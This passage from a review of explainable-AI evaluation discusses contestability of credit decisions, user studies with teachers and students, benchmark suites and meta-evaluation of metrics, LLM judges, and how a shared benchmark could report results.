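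### Do technical explanations help people contest decisions?

Several legal and technical scholars think that SHAP values, counterfactuals and similar outputs can't serve the purpose of these laws. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls explanation rights a misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts examined SHAP and contrastive explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and judged them largely by whether they would help people exercise their rights. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

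Górski argues that when such explanations reach consumers, they create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the borrower learns nothing useful. He compares the lender to a judge, who is expected to justify a ruling by setting out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, not to describe the firing of neurons behind it. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to do the same.

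A lawyer would find a justification easier to attack than a list of weights. But a lender could write a persuasive justification without looking at what its model did, which the word "actually" is meant to rule out. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because a higher court can overturn a ruling if the stated reasons are bad, whereas correcting a lender's justification would not stop the model from treating the next applicant the same way. Górski asks, in the paper's abstract, for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation. Having both avoids the problem if someone checks that they agree.

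Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the more precise objection that an explanation can reveal an error without proving that the contested decision was wrong by the lender's own standards. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved a rejected applicant who earned €10 a month more. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be the approval, so the counterfactual doesn't prove that the rejection was wrong. They show that LIME and Anchors have the same limit, because an explanation that conflicts with common sense reveals an error somewhere near the case but not necessarily in it.

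They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision:

- *Wrong data.* The applicant shows that a recorded value is false, and the model approves the application once someone corrects it.
- *Missing evidence.* The applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.
- *Disagreement between equally good models.* The lender trains many models in the same way and reports how many would have approved the applicant.

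The last of these is weaker than the other two. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person, whichever decision is correct. This minimum cannot exceed 50%, so by itself it can't show that the rejection was probably a mistake. Disagreement among the models is a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision.

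### The best reply and what it requires

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the strongest defence of technical explanations. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the evidence needed to trigger a review, and argue that the right counterfactual can trigger a review. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer's model would have offered an interview to a white candidate with the same record, the applicant has enough evidence to demand a review, and sometimes enough to overturn the decision. This is compatible with the paper by Freiesleben and colleagues, which deliberately leaves discrimination aside.

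Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. Explainers usually look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, or for one that the person could make, such as gaining another year of experience. Someone contesting a decision often needs counterfactuals about features that nobody can easily change, such as race, sex or age. A benchmark that rewarded only achievable changes would penalise the explanations that matter most in a discrimination case.

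A company can also choose a harmless counterfactual from the many that are true. Requiring it to disclose all the relevant ones soon becomes impractical, because every combination of changes needs checking. For example, changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both leads to an interview. Ten yes-or-no features can be changed in 1,023 different combinations.

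Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this, mainly so that people can test corrected data, and argue that the GDPR may already support it. They acknowledge that it could expose company secrets. It would also miss some kinds of discrimination. If race isn't among the model's inputs, no question about race will change the answer, even if the model uses postcodes in a way that has much the same effect.

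An evaluator could test these proposals by giving lawyers the files of rejected applicants. Some files would contain a planted ground for a challenge, such as a wrong payment record, a prohibited feature or an explanation that doesn't match the score, and others would not. One group of lawyers would see only the decision, another would also see the explanation, and a third would see both and could ask the model ten questions. The evaluator would count the real grounds each group found and the challenges it raised without good reason. The evaluator would also record separately whether the evidence justified a review or a reversal.

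## Testing explanations with teachers and students

Schools and universities use AI to flag students who may fail, to mark work and to give feedback. Each use needs its own test, and for each there is an easier measure that evaluators may be tempted to use instead.

| Task | Outcome to measure | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| a teacher decides whether a flagged student needs help, and what kind | whether the chosen help raises the student's later marks | how many ideas the teacher has |
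| a teacher checks an automatic mark | wrong marks caught and right marks left alone | how often the teacher agrees with the AI |
| a student learns from feedback | performance on a later task without the AI | quality of the corrected work |

### Explainers that disagree about failing students

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which students would pass each of five online courses run by a Swiss university. The models used records of students' behaviour, such as how many videos they watched and how early they tried the quizzes. The researchers then applied five explainers, including LIME and two versions of SHAP, to the predictions for 100 students per course.

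The stated reasons depended more on the explainer than on the course. For a signal processing course, LIME gave weight only to what students did in the second half, while another explainer also picked out the opening weeks. A teacher who saw only LIME's explanations might have decided there was no point in stepping in early.

The researchers checked the explainers against the syllabus to find out which were right. Week 4 of the signal processing course teaches skills that students need in week 5, and all three explainers gave some weight to week 4 when explaining predictions about the week 5 assignment. LIME missed the connection between week 9 and the weeks it builds on, 5 and 6. But this test measures plausibility, because a model can predict week 9 results without using anything from week 5, and LIME would then be correct to leave week 5 out.

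In a follow-up, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university teachers, using the first five interviews as a pilot. Each of the other 21 saw three unlabelled explanations for each of two courses and chose the one they trusted most. One came from LIME, one from SHAP, and the researchers had made the third deliberately wrong by presenting signs of passing as signs of failing. These are the choices, converted from the published percentages:

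| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming, taught partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers chose the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42, and random choice would have produced about 14. Only three teachers chose the same explainer for both courses. The researchers suspect that people trusted whatever matched their existing beliefs, but the support for this is weak, because the features teachers expected to matter before seeing any explanations agreed with the explanation they later trusted in only about 26% of cases.

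### When a faithful reason doesn't help the teacher

In the invented course below, half of the 200 students arrived with weak maths, and most of those students gave up on the videos because they couldn't follow them. If the software flags a student as likely to fail, "mainly because of low video watching", the obvious response of telling her to watch more would be useless, even though the explanation is faithful.

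| Students | Watch few videos | Watch most videos |
|---|---|---|
| weak maths | 80 students, 56 fail | 20 students, 14 fail |
| strong maths | 20 students, 2 fail | 80 students, 8 fail |
| all | 100 students, 58 fail | 100 students, 22 fail |

Watching videos makes no difference to any student's result. Students with weak maths fail 70% of the time and students with strong maths 10% of the time, however many videos they watch. The model has only the video records, so it learns the failure rates in the bottom row and gives anyone who watches few videos a 58% chance of failing and everyone else a 22% chance.

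The explanation would pass every test of faithfulness. If an evaluator changes the student's record from "few" to "most", the score falls from 0.58 to 0.22, a comprehensiveness of 0.36. The counterfactual explanation "if you had watched most of the videos, the model would have put you at low risk" is valid, changes one feature and describes something she can do. But if all 100 students in the left-hand column watched every video, 58 of them would still fail.

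The explanation "low video watching" shows that the model's score depends on the video records. The teacher needs to know what would raise the student's mark, and a metric that only reruns the model cannot show that.

The advice could even do harm, because playing the videos lowers the student's score to 22% and removes the flag, although she is as likely to fail as before. A rejected borrower can get the loan by lowering the score enough, since the lender acts on the score, but the student's result depends on an exam that the model does not influence.

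The 21 teachers whom Swamy and colleagues interviewed found this distinction hard to grasp. Time spent on videos helped predict who passed, but the researchers could not say that watching more would help anyone. Eighteen of the teachers still used the explanations to suggest at least one improvement to a course, such as shorter videos or exercises spread more evenly over the weeks. The study did not test whether any of these ideas would raise marks.

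A university could test whether watching more videos helps by encouraging a random half of its flagged students to watch more and comparing exam results. Running a whole course would take too long for a benchmark, but evaluators could use simulated students whose reasons for failing they know. Some teachers would see only the flag, and others would also see the explanation. Each would choose between options such as extra maths, a reminder about the videos and no action, and the score would be the average effect of those choices on the simulated marks. A few of the simulated students should really need to watch more videos, because otherwise teachers could score well by ignoring videos.

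In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier step, in which teachers work out what a student has and hasn't mastered. They randomly assigned 21 trainee teachers to three groups. The first worked from students' answers alone, the second also had statistics such as the difficulty of each question, and the third had the statistics plus explanations of the software's diagnosis. Between the first test and the second, the average error fell by 0.013 in the first group, 0.033 in the second and 0.063 in the third.

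Only the last of these falls was statistically significant. The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.46 for explanations against no support), so the result doesn't show that explanations helped. All three groups had also explored the full system, including its explanations, before the second test, which may have narrowed the differences. With about seven people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

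### Catching a wrong mark

For the task of checking an AI's judgement, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, ran the kind of comparison used in the clinical trials, with and without explanations. Their 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it mentioned effort instead of just "good job". The AI was right in 80% of cases. It explained its answers in writing, by highlighting words, or both. These are the tutors' results:

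| Tutors saw | Wrong where the AI was wrong | Wrong where the AI was right | Accuracy | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 52% | 25% | 70% | 6.7 |
| AI's answer | 66% | 21% | 70% | 5.9 |
| answer and highlights | 65% | 20% | 71% | 11.1 |
| answer and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% | 10.3 |
| answer and both | 72% | 16% | 73% | 11.9 |

Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no clear effect in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both took more time. The lay people did slightly better than the tutors overall (75% against 71%) because they followed the AI more often. Both groups would have done better by always agreeing with it.

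The small gain from written reasons therefore depends on the AI being fairly accurate. Based on the table's figures, if the tutors followed a weaker AI's advice just as readily, written reasons would lower their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. Judging a sentence of praise is also much quicker than marking an essay, so the results may not apply to a teacher with thirty essays to check.

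*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial involving real marking in a university economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The AI judged whether each essay met each item in the marking guide and highlighted the sentences behind its judgement. The assistants corrected 11.3% of these judgements. The researchers planted no errors, so it isn't clear how many the assistants missed. An expert who checked 60 essays disagreed with the same marking system on 15.4% of items, so the assistants probably missed some errors.

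The assistants said it was easier to catch the AI being too strict than too lenient. An assistant will look for a point that the AI reports missing, but may move on if the AI reports that everything is there. Lenient errors may also be worse for students. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues in which marking wrong answers as correct harmed learning, while marking correct answers as wrong harmed only some students. A marking test should therefore include planted errors of both kinds and report the results for each separately.

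The evaluator's choice of student answers also matters, because a marking test made up of obvious passes and failures would miss the cases where teachers most need help. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared AI and expert marks for about 800 high-school students' answers to two biology questions, and found that the marks agreed well on very good and very bad answers, with most of the disagreement on middling ones. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that an AI marked handwritten university exams 0.68 marks too high on average, and advises against replacing a human marker with it for students close to a grade boundary.

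### Learning as the outcome

Feedback can improve a piece of work without teaching its author anything. A student who pastes in a corrected paragraph has a better essay but may not know what was wrong with the original paragraph. A test of learning should therefore measure how well the student does later without help.

In the economics trial, each student received AI-assisted feedback on one assignment and ordinary feedback on the other. Revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher with AI-assisted feedback, a moderate effect (d = 0.50), but the AI system that had suggested the feedback also scored the essays. A later test, marked by people who did not know who had received which feedback, showed no significant difference. Lu and colleagues compared test results between students with equally good final drafts, which could hide any learning that came from writing a better draft.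 By their figures, however, that learning would add less than half a percentage point.

A smaller experiment produced the opposite pattern. Chen (2025), in *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, had 39 students write the abstract of a research paper with an AI's help. All saw a dashboard with AI scores for their work, and 22 could also see why they had received each score. Those 22 students wrote no better abstracts than the others, but they scored higher on a test about how to write abstracts (90.0% against 81.8%, p = 0.026).

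The test had ten questions, so the difference is less than one question per student. Chen reports no earlier test showing that the groups started at the same level. The version with explanations also offered advice and a chat function, either of which could have taught the students something. A fairer comparison would give both groups the advice and the chat but explain the scores to only one.

Orgill and colleagues tested a more general kind of openness. They told 81 programming students how accurate an automatic marker had been on earlier students' answers, and that it judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords. They told another 74 students only that an AI would mark their work. The informed group rated the marker as more accurate (0.90 against 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but the groups' test scores did not differ. Neither group improved during the short exercise, so the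 study could hardly have detected an effect on learning.

### What a shared benchmark could use

There is much less evidence from teachers and students than there is in medicine. Ud Din and colleagues' review found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations in medical imaging alone. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025) covers definitions and challenges of explainable AI in education but doesn't give a comparable count. Wei and colleagues say that using explanations to support teachers' own learning and reflection is underexplored.

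Many of the existing studies measure opinions. Deriyeva and Paassen (2025), in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, found that 12 university teachers preferred explanations written by a language model. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), 114 students preferred such explanations to traditional ones about 90% of the time. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* reports that 41 chemistry teachers understood explanations based on the subject better than ones based on data. Measuring understanding is closer to what matters than measuring opinions, but it still doesn't measure decisions about students.

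Measuring trust is a particularly poor substitute for measuring learning or good decisions. The eight students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they feared looking foolish in front of a person. An explanation could therefore change how much students trust an AI without changing how much they use it.

Some measures could transfer directly from medicine. For example, testers could plant a marking error in the same way that they plant a faulty lactate reading in a sepsis alert. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert measured trust among 37 adolescents who received real, placebo or no explanations. A benchmark could use the same three groups to measure decisions instead, in any profession.

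The later test without help is specific to teaching, because a doctor can keep using a good explanation for every patient, but a student eventually has to manage without one. Students also change their behaviour to suit the marker. Orgill and colleagues cite earlier research in which students wrongly believed that an automatic marker looked only for keywords, and often wrote poor answers as a result. If a marker did work that way, a faithful explanation would lead students to include keywords. Their marks would rise, and only a test marked by someone else would show that they had learned the wrong thing.

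Explanations of why software recommended an exercise don't always meet young learners' needs but can help their teachers, according to *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024). A benchmark for schools would therefore need to test explanations separately with students and teachers, even when both see the same recommendation.

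## Building and checking a shared benchmark

The tests suggested so far for doctors, borrowers, lawyers and teachers have a lot in common, and researchers have already published several suites of automatic metrics. A shared benchmark could borrow from both, but its designers would have to check the metrics first, because a metric can be as faulty as an explainer.

### What existing suites contain

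Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, has more than 30 metrics. Schiller and colleagues cite a survey in which it covered only six of the twelve Co-12 properties, though that was more than any other toolkit. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) complain that Quantus has trouble matching human judgement, that the OpenXAI suite relies on synthetic data, and that the M4 suite measures faithfulness but not robustness. The complaint about human judgement matters little for faithfulness, which people can't assess by looking at an explanation. Synthetic data can be an advantage if the evaluator knows how the model reaches its answers.

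*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) describes LATEC, a benchmark that compares 17 explainers on 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It uses photographs, medical images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace the shape of an object), for 7,560 combinations in all. An explainer's rank can depend heavily on the choice of metric. On images, one explainer for transformer models came first of 17 on three faithfulness metrics and last on sufficiency. Its average rank was 7.5, so the average alone would make it look mediocre. For four other explainers, the metrics agreed clearly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

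Results also depended on the type of data. LIME's average rank for faithfulness was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds. Within one type of data, rankings were mostly consistent across datasets and models.

Klein and colleagues distrust their own complexity metrics. These treat every pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact patch, although most people would probably find the patch easier to read. LATEC also only compares explainers with each other, without testing whether the best one is faithful enough to use. It involves no users and no text or tabular data.

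Newer suites fill some of these gaps:

- *ExplainBench* (2025) runs SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations, on socially sensitive datasets.
- *XAI-Units* (2025) applies unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program.
- *DocXEval* (2026) covers models that read documents. It ranks explainers on each criterion but warns that a difference in rank may not be statistically significant.

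*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) adapts LATEC's approach to a clinical model and adds plausibility as a criterion. It treats explainers as clinically preferable if they rank high on both faithfulness and plausibility. That rule could reject a faithful heatmap that exposes a faulty model, as could an early plausibility test in the FDA researchers' framework.

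### Checking a metric before adopting it

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a complex model. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that evaluators can test whether a metric is reliable but not whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Evaluators can get around part of this problem by writing a simple model themselves. Four checks are practical:

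| Check | What the evaluator does | The metric fails if |
|---|---|---|
| known model | writes a model that ignores certain features | it rewards an explanation for naming an ignored feature |
| damaged explanation | shuffles an explanation's numbers and leaves the model alone | the score doesn't get worse |
| repeatability | reruns the metric, and tries it on other cases | explainers change places without good reason |
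| agreement | compares metrics that test the same claim | their results are nearly unrelated |

For the first check, the evaluator has to know how the model works as well as what is in the data. If a model is trained on artificial loan records in which only debt predicts default, it might still pick up a chance pattern in account history, and an explanation that named account history would then be correct. Hedström and colleagues warn of the same problem with datasets that come with ready-made "true" explanations. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) is a recent proposal of this general kind. If a metric fails on a small handwritten model, that is a good reason to drop it, though a pass doesn't guarantee that it will work on X-rays.

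Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a tool that checks metrics by altering the input or the model. Small alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged should hardly affect a metric's score, while large ones that change the class should make it clearly worse. The tool averages four results, each between 0 and 1. The table shows these results for two faithfulness metrics on ImageNet photographs, along with the expected results for two useless metrics, one that always gives the same number and one that gives random numbers.

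| Result | Same number | Random numbers | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar scores after a small change | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| different scores after a large change | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| same ranking of explainers after a small change | 1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| worse scores after a large change | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| average | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

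Pixel-flipping, a version of the deletion curve, did fairly well. Faithfulness correlation behaved almost exactly like a random number generator. It might do better with other settings, but an evaluator who saw only the average of 0.48 could easily conclude that the metric is half reliable.

MetaQuantus may penalize a sound faithfulness metric for giving two equally accurate explanations the same score. When it scrambles the model, it also produces a new explanation, and a good explainer should describe a scrambled model as accurately as an intact one. Shuffling the explanation and leaving the model unchanged avoids this problem. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) has since used MetaQuantus to compare existing metrics with modified versions of them.

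Schiller and colleagues ran further checks, partly based on the work of Tomsett and colleagues. They studied explanations of why a model is unsure of its prediction, in this case about the quality of a wine. They included LIME and SHAP because explainers that use random samples break an assumption of the researchers' method, so good metrics should give them poor scores. The repeatability metric did. When the researchers reran SHAP, the new order of the features was unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.005). But relative input stability, a robustness metric, gave SHAP the best score, 4.5 against 24.1 for the runner-up, where lower is better.

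The likely reason is that SHAP spread its numbers almost evenly over the 11 features. Its complexity was 2.378, out of a maximum of ln 11, or 2.398. Nearly equal numbers barely change from one case to the next, so they look stable, but tiny differences change their order each time. The same metric ranked the explainers very differently from one wine to another (an average correlation of 0.136). A benchmark could still use this metric, but only alongside a test that catches explanations that barely distinguish between features.

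### Replacing human raters with a language model

Trials with doctors or lawyers are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to have a language model do the rating instead. Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *XAI-Arena*. They asked GPT-5.4 to play an end user, a manager, a data scientist or a machine learning developer, and to rate explanations from five explainers on eight qualities, each from 1 to 7. This produced 17,252 evaluations. They based their main analysis on the 9,988 that used text without charts.

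The persona accounted for 71% of the variation in rated simplicity but only 7% of the variation in rated faithfulness. This looks encouraging because simplicity depends on the reader and faithfulness doesn't, but lower marks for simplicity may only show that the model followed its instructions, which said that the end user had "no technical background" and wanted something clear and simple. No persona was a clinician, a lawyer or a teacher.

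The ratings of faithfulness are harder to defend. The judge, a language model, never ran the model whose explanations it rated. It was shown the explainer's name, which accounted for 87% of the variation in rated faithfulness, and SHAP scored 2.23 points higher than LIME. The judge was trained on a lot of text about both, so their reputations may have influenced its ratings. Swapping the labels, so that LIME's numbers appeared under SHAP's name, would test this.

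Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings with automatic metrics for SHAP and LIME. Rated faithfulness rose with the stability of the explanations (a correlation of 0.75) but was almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test (−0.13). The judge saw one explanation at a time, so it couldn't have observed how explanations changed between similar cases. The researchers acknowledge that the link with stability may partly arise because SHAP scored higher on both. Adding a chart raised the ratings for all eight qualities, including faithfulness, although a chart doesn't make an explanation truer to the model.

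The study's main evidence that the judge can replace human raters is a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings of 48 participants. The correlation is based on 32 pairs of average ratings, covering eight qualities for each of four explanations. All four explain a prediction that one customer would leave a phone company. A correlation like this could arise if people and the judge both rate explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness, even if they disagree about which explanation is best. For individual qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for whether the explanation helped people act, but none of these is reliable because each is based on only four explanations.

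Other judges didn't always agree with GPT-5.4 either:

| Quality | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 and Mistral Small 4 | Claude and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| simplicity | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| overall interpretability | 0.67 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend LLM judges for screening large numbers of explanations, not as a replacement for people.

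### Clinicians and an LLM judge on the same explanations

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with clinicians in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Their explainer groups the data behind a prediction about an intensive care patient into clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury. For each of 50 patients, a language model wrote one short text from the explainer's output and another from the output of integrated gradients. Four specialist doctors and GPT-4o then chose the better text in each pair or called a tie.

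| Question | Doctors' majority: new explainer / integrated gradients / tie | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Which identifies clinical concepts better? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Which is more faithful to its source analysis? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The last row shows more ties for the doctors than for GPT-4o mostly because it combines the doctors' votes. Individually, the doctors called 45, 0, 23 and 41 of the pairs tied, an average of 27, which is close to GPT-4o's 24. Their agreement with each other on particular pairs was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.06), and their agreement with GPT-4o was also close to chance (0.08). "Faithful" here means only that the text matches the explainer's output, so neither the doctors nor GPT-4o judged whether the text was faithful to the model.

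On the other two questions, the judge and the doctors preferred the same explainer overall but disagreed about individual patients. Overall agreement might be enough for choosing between two explainers, but it isn't enough for approving the explanation that a doctor will read about a particular patient.

The judge's preference also depended heavily on wording. In the original comparison, GPT-4o preferred the new explainer's text on clinical concepts by 33 to 15. Yeo and colleagues then had a language model group the integrated gradients results into concepts for each patient before writing the text. The attribution was the same, but the judge now preferred integrated gradients by 39 to 11.

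A stronger LLM judge might rate explanations more consistently, but it still couldn't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If it had access to the model, it could remove features and rerun it, as the FAX system does, and base its verdict on the results. A benchmark could reasonably use LLM judges to check whether a text matches a stored record, or to discard obviously bad drafts before a trial, but it should mix in deliberately damaged explanations to test whether the judge detects them.

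### A common core and a module for each role

The core of a shared benchmark would test explanations against the model, without participants. It would begin with a written claim, such as "the score would fall without these features", because the claim determines which metric applies. It would then test:

- *faithfulness*, by removing or keeping the named features and reporting how unusual the altered inputs are;
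- *robustness*, by rerunning the explainer and making realistic changes to the case;
- *contrastivity*, with foils that the evaluator chose before seeing any explanations.

The benchmark would compare every explainer with the same two controls, a random explanation and a real one from a different case. For explanations written by language models, it would replace tests that need a list of features with tests that use planted cues and predictions about new cases.

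The modules would test whether people do a job better:

| Role | Task | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| clinician | decide whether an alert rests on a faulty reading | faulty readings caught, real cases dismissed |
| patient | explain what the alert means | correct answers, false items noticed |
| borrower | find a planted error in a credit file | errors found |
| lawyer | find grounds for challenging a decision | real grounds found, baseless challenges |
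| teacher | check automatic marks | wrong marks caught, right marks left alone |
| student | learn from feedback | score on a later test without AI |
| auditor | pick out flawed models | flawed models found, sound ones rejected |

The tasks differ, but all the modules can use the four conditions suggested for hospital trials: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with its real explanation, and the answer with an explanation from another case. If teachers do better with the real explanation than with the one from another case and doctors don't, that difference is evidence about how each group uses explanations.

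A fixed reporting sheet would list the results separately. Unlike the scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues, it would give measured values and say what they should be compared with. Here is part of a sheet for the invented loan, where the notice gives debt and missed payments as the reasons:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and task | denied applicant, looking for errors in the record |
| Claim | the denial score would be lower without these two features |
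| Reference profile | applicant with nothing adverse |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.70 (average for a random pair of features: 0.47) |
| Sufficiency, lower is better | 0.05 (random pair: 0.12) |
| Repeated runs | identical, because the calculation is exact |
| Other reference profiles | same two reasons with one of the two alternatives |
| Foil | approval, which clearing both features would achieve |
| Known omission | clearing debt and short history would also lead to approval |
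| Planted errors found by applicants | not tested |
| Explanations withheld | none |

Readers can judge the other figures against those for a random pair, and the "not tested" label stops a lender from presenting good core results as evidence that applicants understand the notice.

The last row matters because some systems hold back explanations they expect to be poor. The filter that Stradiotti and colleagues trained did well on simulated judgements of quality, and they also tested it on human ratings. They collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will become a goal, and left out explanations on which raters disagreed too much. The filter scored 0.64 at separating good explanations from bad, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own confidence scored 0.46, so a lender or hospital can't assume that confident predictions come with good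 explanations.

A system can score higher by withholding some explanations. Suppose one system explains all 100 decisions and 75 of the explanations are good, while another explains only 60 and 54 are good. The second system's explanations are 90% good, but 40 people get none. A benchmark should report both the share of explanations that are good and the share of decisions explained, and whether some groups of people go without explanations more often. It should also check which explanations the filter has learned to reject. The football raters scored how far they agreed with each explanation, and a filter trained on such ratings could hide the accurate but odd-looking explanations that reveal a faulty model.

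### Why one total misleads

A buyer comparing two explainers will want a single number. Suppose X and Y have these scores, all from 0 to 1:

| | Faithfulness | Robustness | Contrastivity | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Y wins when all three qualities have equal weight, but X wins once faithfulness gets more than about 54% of the total, if the other two share the rest equally. Whether 50% or 60% is right depends on what the explanation is for, so it can't be determined by measurement. A lawyer's expert who must explain a past decision can tolerate poor contrastivity better than a doctor choosing between two diagnoses.

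The total also gives 0.1 of robustness the same weight as 0.1 of faithfulness. That equivalence is doubtful because of how the measures are scaled. The local Lipschitz ratio, for example, changes with the units of the inputs.

Klein and colleagues prefer ranks because they avoid the problem of units, but which of two explainers has the better average rank can depend on what other explainers are included. Between X and Y alone, Y has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). If we add two weak explainers that score 0.8 and 0.7 on faithfulness and 0.3 on everything else, Y drops to fourth place on faithfulness and its average becomes 2.0. X still averages 1.67, so it now beats Y, although neither one's scores have changed. A vendor could exploit this by choosing which rivals to enter. Klein and colleagues reduce the danger by publishing the rank on every metric and how much the ranks vary,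 and they test whether differences are significant.

A benchmark can avoid both problems by publishing the separate scores and letting each user set minimum values. A hospital that requires at least 0.8 for faithfulness would reject Y, and one that requires at least 0.7 for robustness would reject X. If both requirements are justified, neither explainer is good enough, and an average would not show that.

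### The case for purely local standards

One could accept all this and still argue, with considerable evidence, that each profession should write its own standard. Different tasks need different metrics, a faithful explanation can still be useless to a teacher, and US credit law and European data protection law have different requirements. A common test also gives developers a single target to train on.

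Local standards have a serious weakness, however. Seth and Sankarapu point out that anyone who can adjust a metric's settings can often get the result they want, and a profession with few technical experts would struggle to notice. Metrics have the same flaws in every profession, so a school district shouldn't have to discover for itself that a robustness metric gives high scores to nearly uniform explanations, or that faithfulness correlation can behave like random numbers. Shared controls also let a bank learn from a hospital's trial, which it can't do if the two used different comparison groups.

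Seth and Sankarapu want both robust core metrics and benchmarks for each field. The division of labour could follow what each side knows. The core would set how to carry out a test, which controls to include and what to report. Each profession would choose the claim, the reference profile, the foils, the task and the pass marks. A profession could also skip a core test that doesn't apply to its claim, as long as it records this on the sheet.
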